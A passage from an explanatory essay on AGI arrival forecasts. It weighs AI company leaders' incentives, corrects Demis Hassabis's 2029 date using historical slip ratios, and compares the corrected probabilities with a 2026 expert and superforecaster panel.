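Company leaders also have a financial incentive to predict early dates, because an early AGI date makes their companies' shares look more valuable. 凤凰网 reports annualized revenue of more than $65 billion for Anthropic and about $40 billion for OpenAI, and says both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. Marcus argues that Musk's errors always go in the direction that raises his companies' share prices, and that he has no reason to stop while journalists repeat his forecasts without mentioning the earlier ones.

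It is harder to show that money drives the other leaders' dates. Hassabis, whose laboratory belongs to Google and does not have to sell its own shares, has usually named later dates than Musk or Amodei. That fits Marcus's argument, but his stricter definition of AGI would explain it equally well. Hassabis also runs a drug company, Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. 澎湃新闻 presents the company's progress as one basis for his latest revision. The company's reported gains in predicting how drugs bind to proteins may be relevant to that revision, but the investment shows only that investors share his optimism.

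On balance, the leaders belong with Gates because they are well informed, in charge of the work and selling the result. That is enough reason to expect their forecasts that look several years ahead to come true somewhat late, though not necessarily as late as his.

### Hassabis's date, corrected three ways

Hassabis's forecast is the best one to correct because it is recent, gives a range and comes with a fairly firm definition of AGI. He has also proposed a test for whether AGI has arrived, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test. A system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity by itself. The middle of his range is April 2029, two and a half years after October 2026.

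Moving the date later means multiplying those two and a half years by a slip ratio. The pace of *AI 2027* implies a ratio of about 1.3, which gives early 2030. The median ratio for the 1997 speech forecasts, 2.3, gives mid-2032, and the chess forecast's ratio of 4 gives October 2036. The first ratio is the most relevant because it comes from forecasts about the same technology and companies, although those forecasts have been tested for less than two years.

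The correction towards earlier dates applies only to a reader who doubts that AGI will come. Suppose she gives AGI a 60 percent chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, accepts April 2029 as the median date, with errors of about a factor of two either way. Her overall probability that AGI has arrived then reaches 50 percent in September 2031, the date by which she gives it a five-sixths chance of having arrived if it ever does (five-sixths of 60 percent is 50 percent). If the leaders' record raises her 60 percent to 85, as in the earlier example of good and poor judges, that date moves to September 2029.

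Widening the forecast keeps April 2029 as the median date. If the typical error is a factor of two, two-thirds of the probability falls between January 2028 and October 2031. If it is a factor of four, the same share falls between June 2027 and October 2036.

Hassabis's own revisions are a good reason to widen forecast ranges. In June he gave a range of three to five years, and in October he gave two to three. Two-thirds of the October range falls before the June range begins. He had allowed an extra year either way, which just covers the change, but that margin was supposed to last for years and he used most of it in four months. The October range is probably too narrow as well.

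### Joining direction and timing

A reader who learns from the same record that leaders are usually right about what will arrive, and usually too early about when, has to make two corrections at once. They combine by multiplication:

chance of AGI by 2040 = chance it ever comes × chance it comes by 2040, if it comes

A sceptic might give AGI a 60 percent chance of ever coming and, if it comes, a 50 percent chance of coming by the end of 2040. Her total probability of AGI by that date is 0.60 × 0.50, or 30 percent. The record raises the first number to 85 percent and lowers the second to 40 percent, so her new total is 0.85 × 0.40, or 34 percent. A believer who is certain AGI will come changes only the second number, so his total falls from 50 percent to 40 percent.

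Like Anna and Ben, the two move in opposite directions on the same evidence, and they end up 6 points apart instead of 20.

The sceptic's total rises because her belief in direction grew by a factor of 1.42, while her chance of arrival by 2040 shrank by a factor of only 1.25. If the record had cut that chance to 35 percent instead of 40, her total would have stayed almost unchanged. Under the same assumptions about good and poor judges, someone whose belief in direction starts at 70 percent ends at about 87.5 percent, a factor of 1.25, so the two corrections cancel out. Together, the corrections should lower the probability of AGI by 2040 for anyone who started above 70 percent and raise it for anyone who started below.

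The year also matters. To extend the example to other years, suppose the waits follow a lognormal distribution with a typical error of a factor of three. Lowering the chance for 2040 from 50 to 40 percent then means making every wait about a third longer, which is close to the delay in *AI 2027* so far.

| Chance of AGI by the end of | Sceptic, before | Sceptic, after | Believer, before | Believer, after |
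|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 7% | 13% | 8% |
| 2040 | 30% | 34% | 50% | 40% |
| 2100 | 56% | 76% | 94% | 90% |

The sceptic should find AGI by 2030 slightly less likely than before and AGI this century much more likely. Expecting delay mostly lowers the probability of AGI in the next few years, while doubt about direction limits the probability for every year. Whether the leaders' record seems to support her therefore depends on whether she asks about 2030 or 2100.

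Her median date moves from 2067 to 2050. The believer's moves from 2040 to 2045.

### An outside panel

The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

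The sceptic's corrected median is also 2050, but it isn't comparable with the panel's, because hers includes the chance that AGI never comes and the panel's question excluded it. Once both readers assume that AGI arrives this century, their forecasts are the same, since they disagreed only about direction. The correction moves their shared median from late 2039 to early 2043, which is still four to seven years earlier than the panel's. These readers' starting dates are invented, so the useful part of the comparison is the size of the correction, which stretches waits by a third and closes less than half of the gap with the panel.

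The gap between the panel and Hassabis is much wider. A reader would have to multiply his two and a half years by about 8 to reach 2047 and by more than 9 to reach 2050. Both multipliers are over twice the chess forecast's ratio and exceed the 7.7 for dictation on PCs, the worst in the speech surveys. The usual lateness of enthusiasts' forecasts can't explain a gap that large.

Part of the gap may come from the question's wording. It covers "every" occupation, so a single profession that is hard to automate could delay the date for years after Hassabis's standard for AGI had been met. Part may come from timing, because Hassabis, Kokotajlo and Lifland have all moved their dates earlier since the panel answered. Todd's finding that experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress also suggests that the panel's dates may be too late. A reader who adopts 2047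 or 2050 as a corrected version of the leaders' dates is therefore relying mostly on the panel's view of AI, and only a little on the leaders' record of being late.
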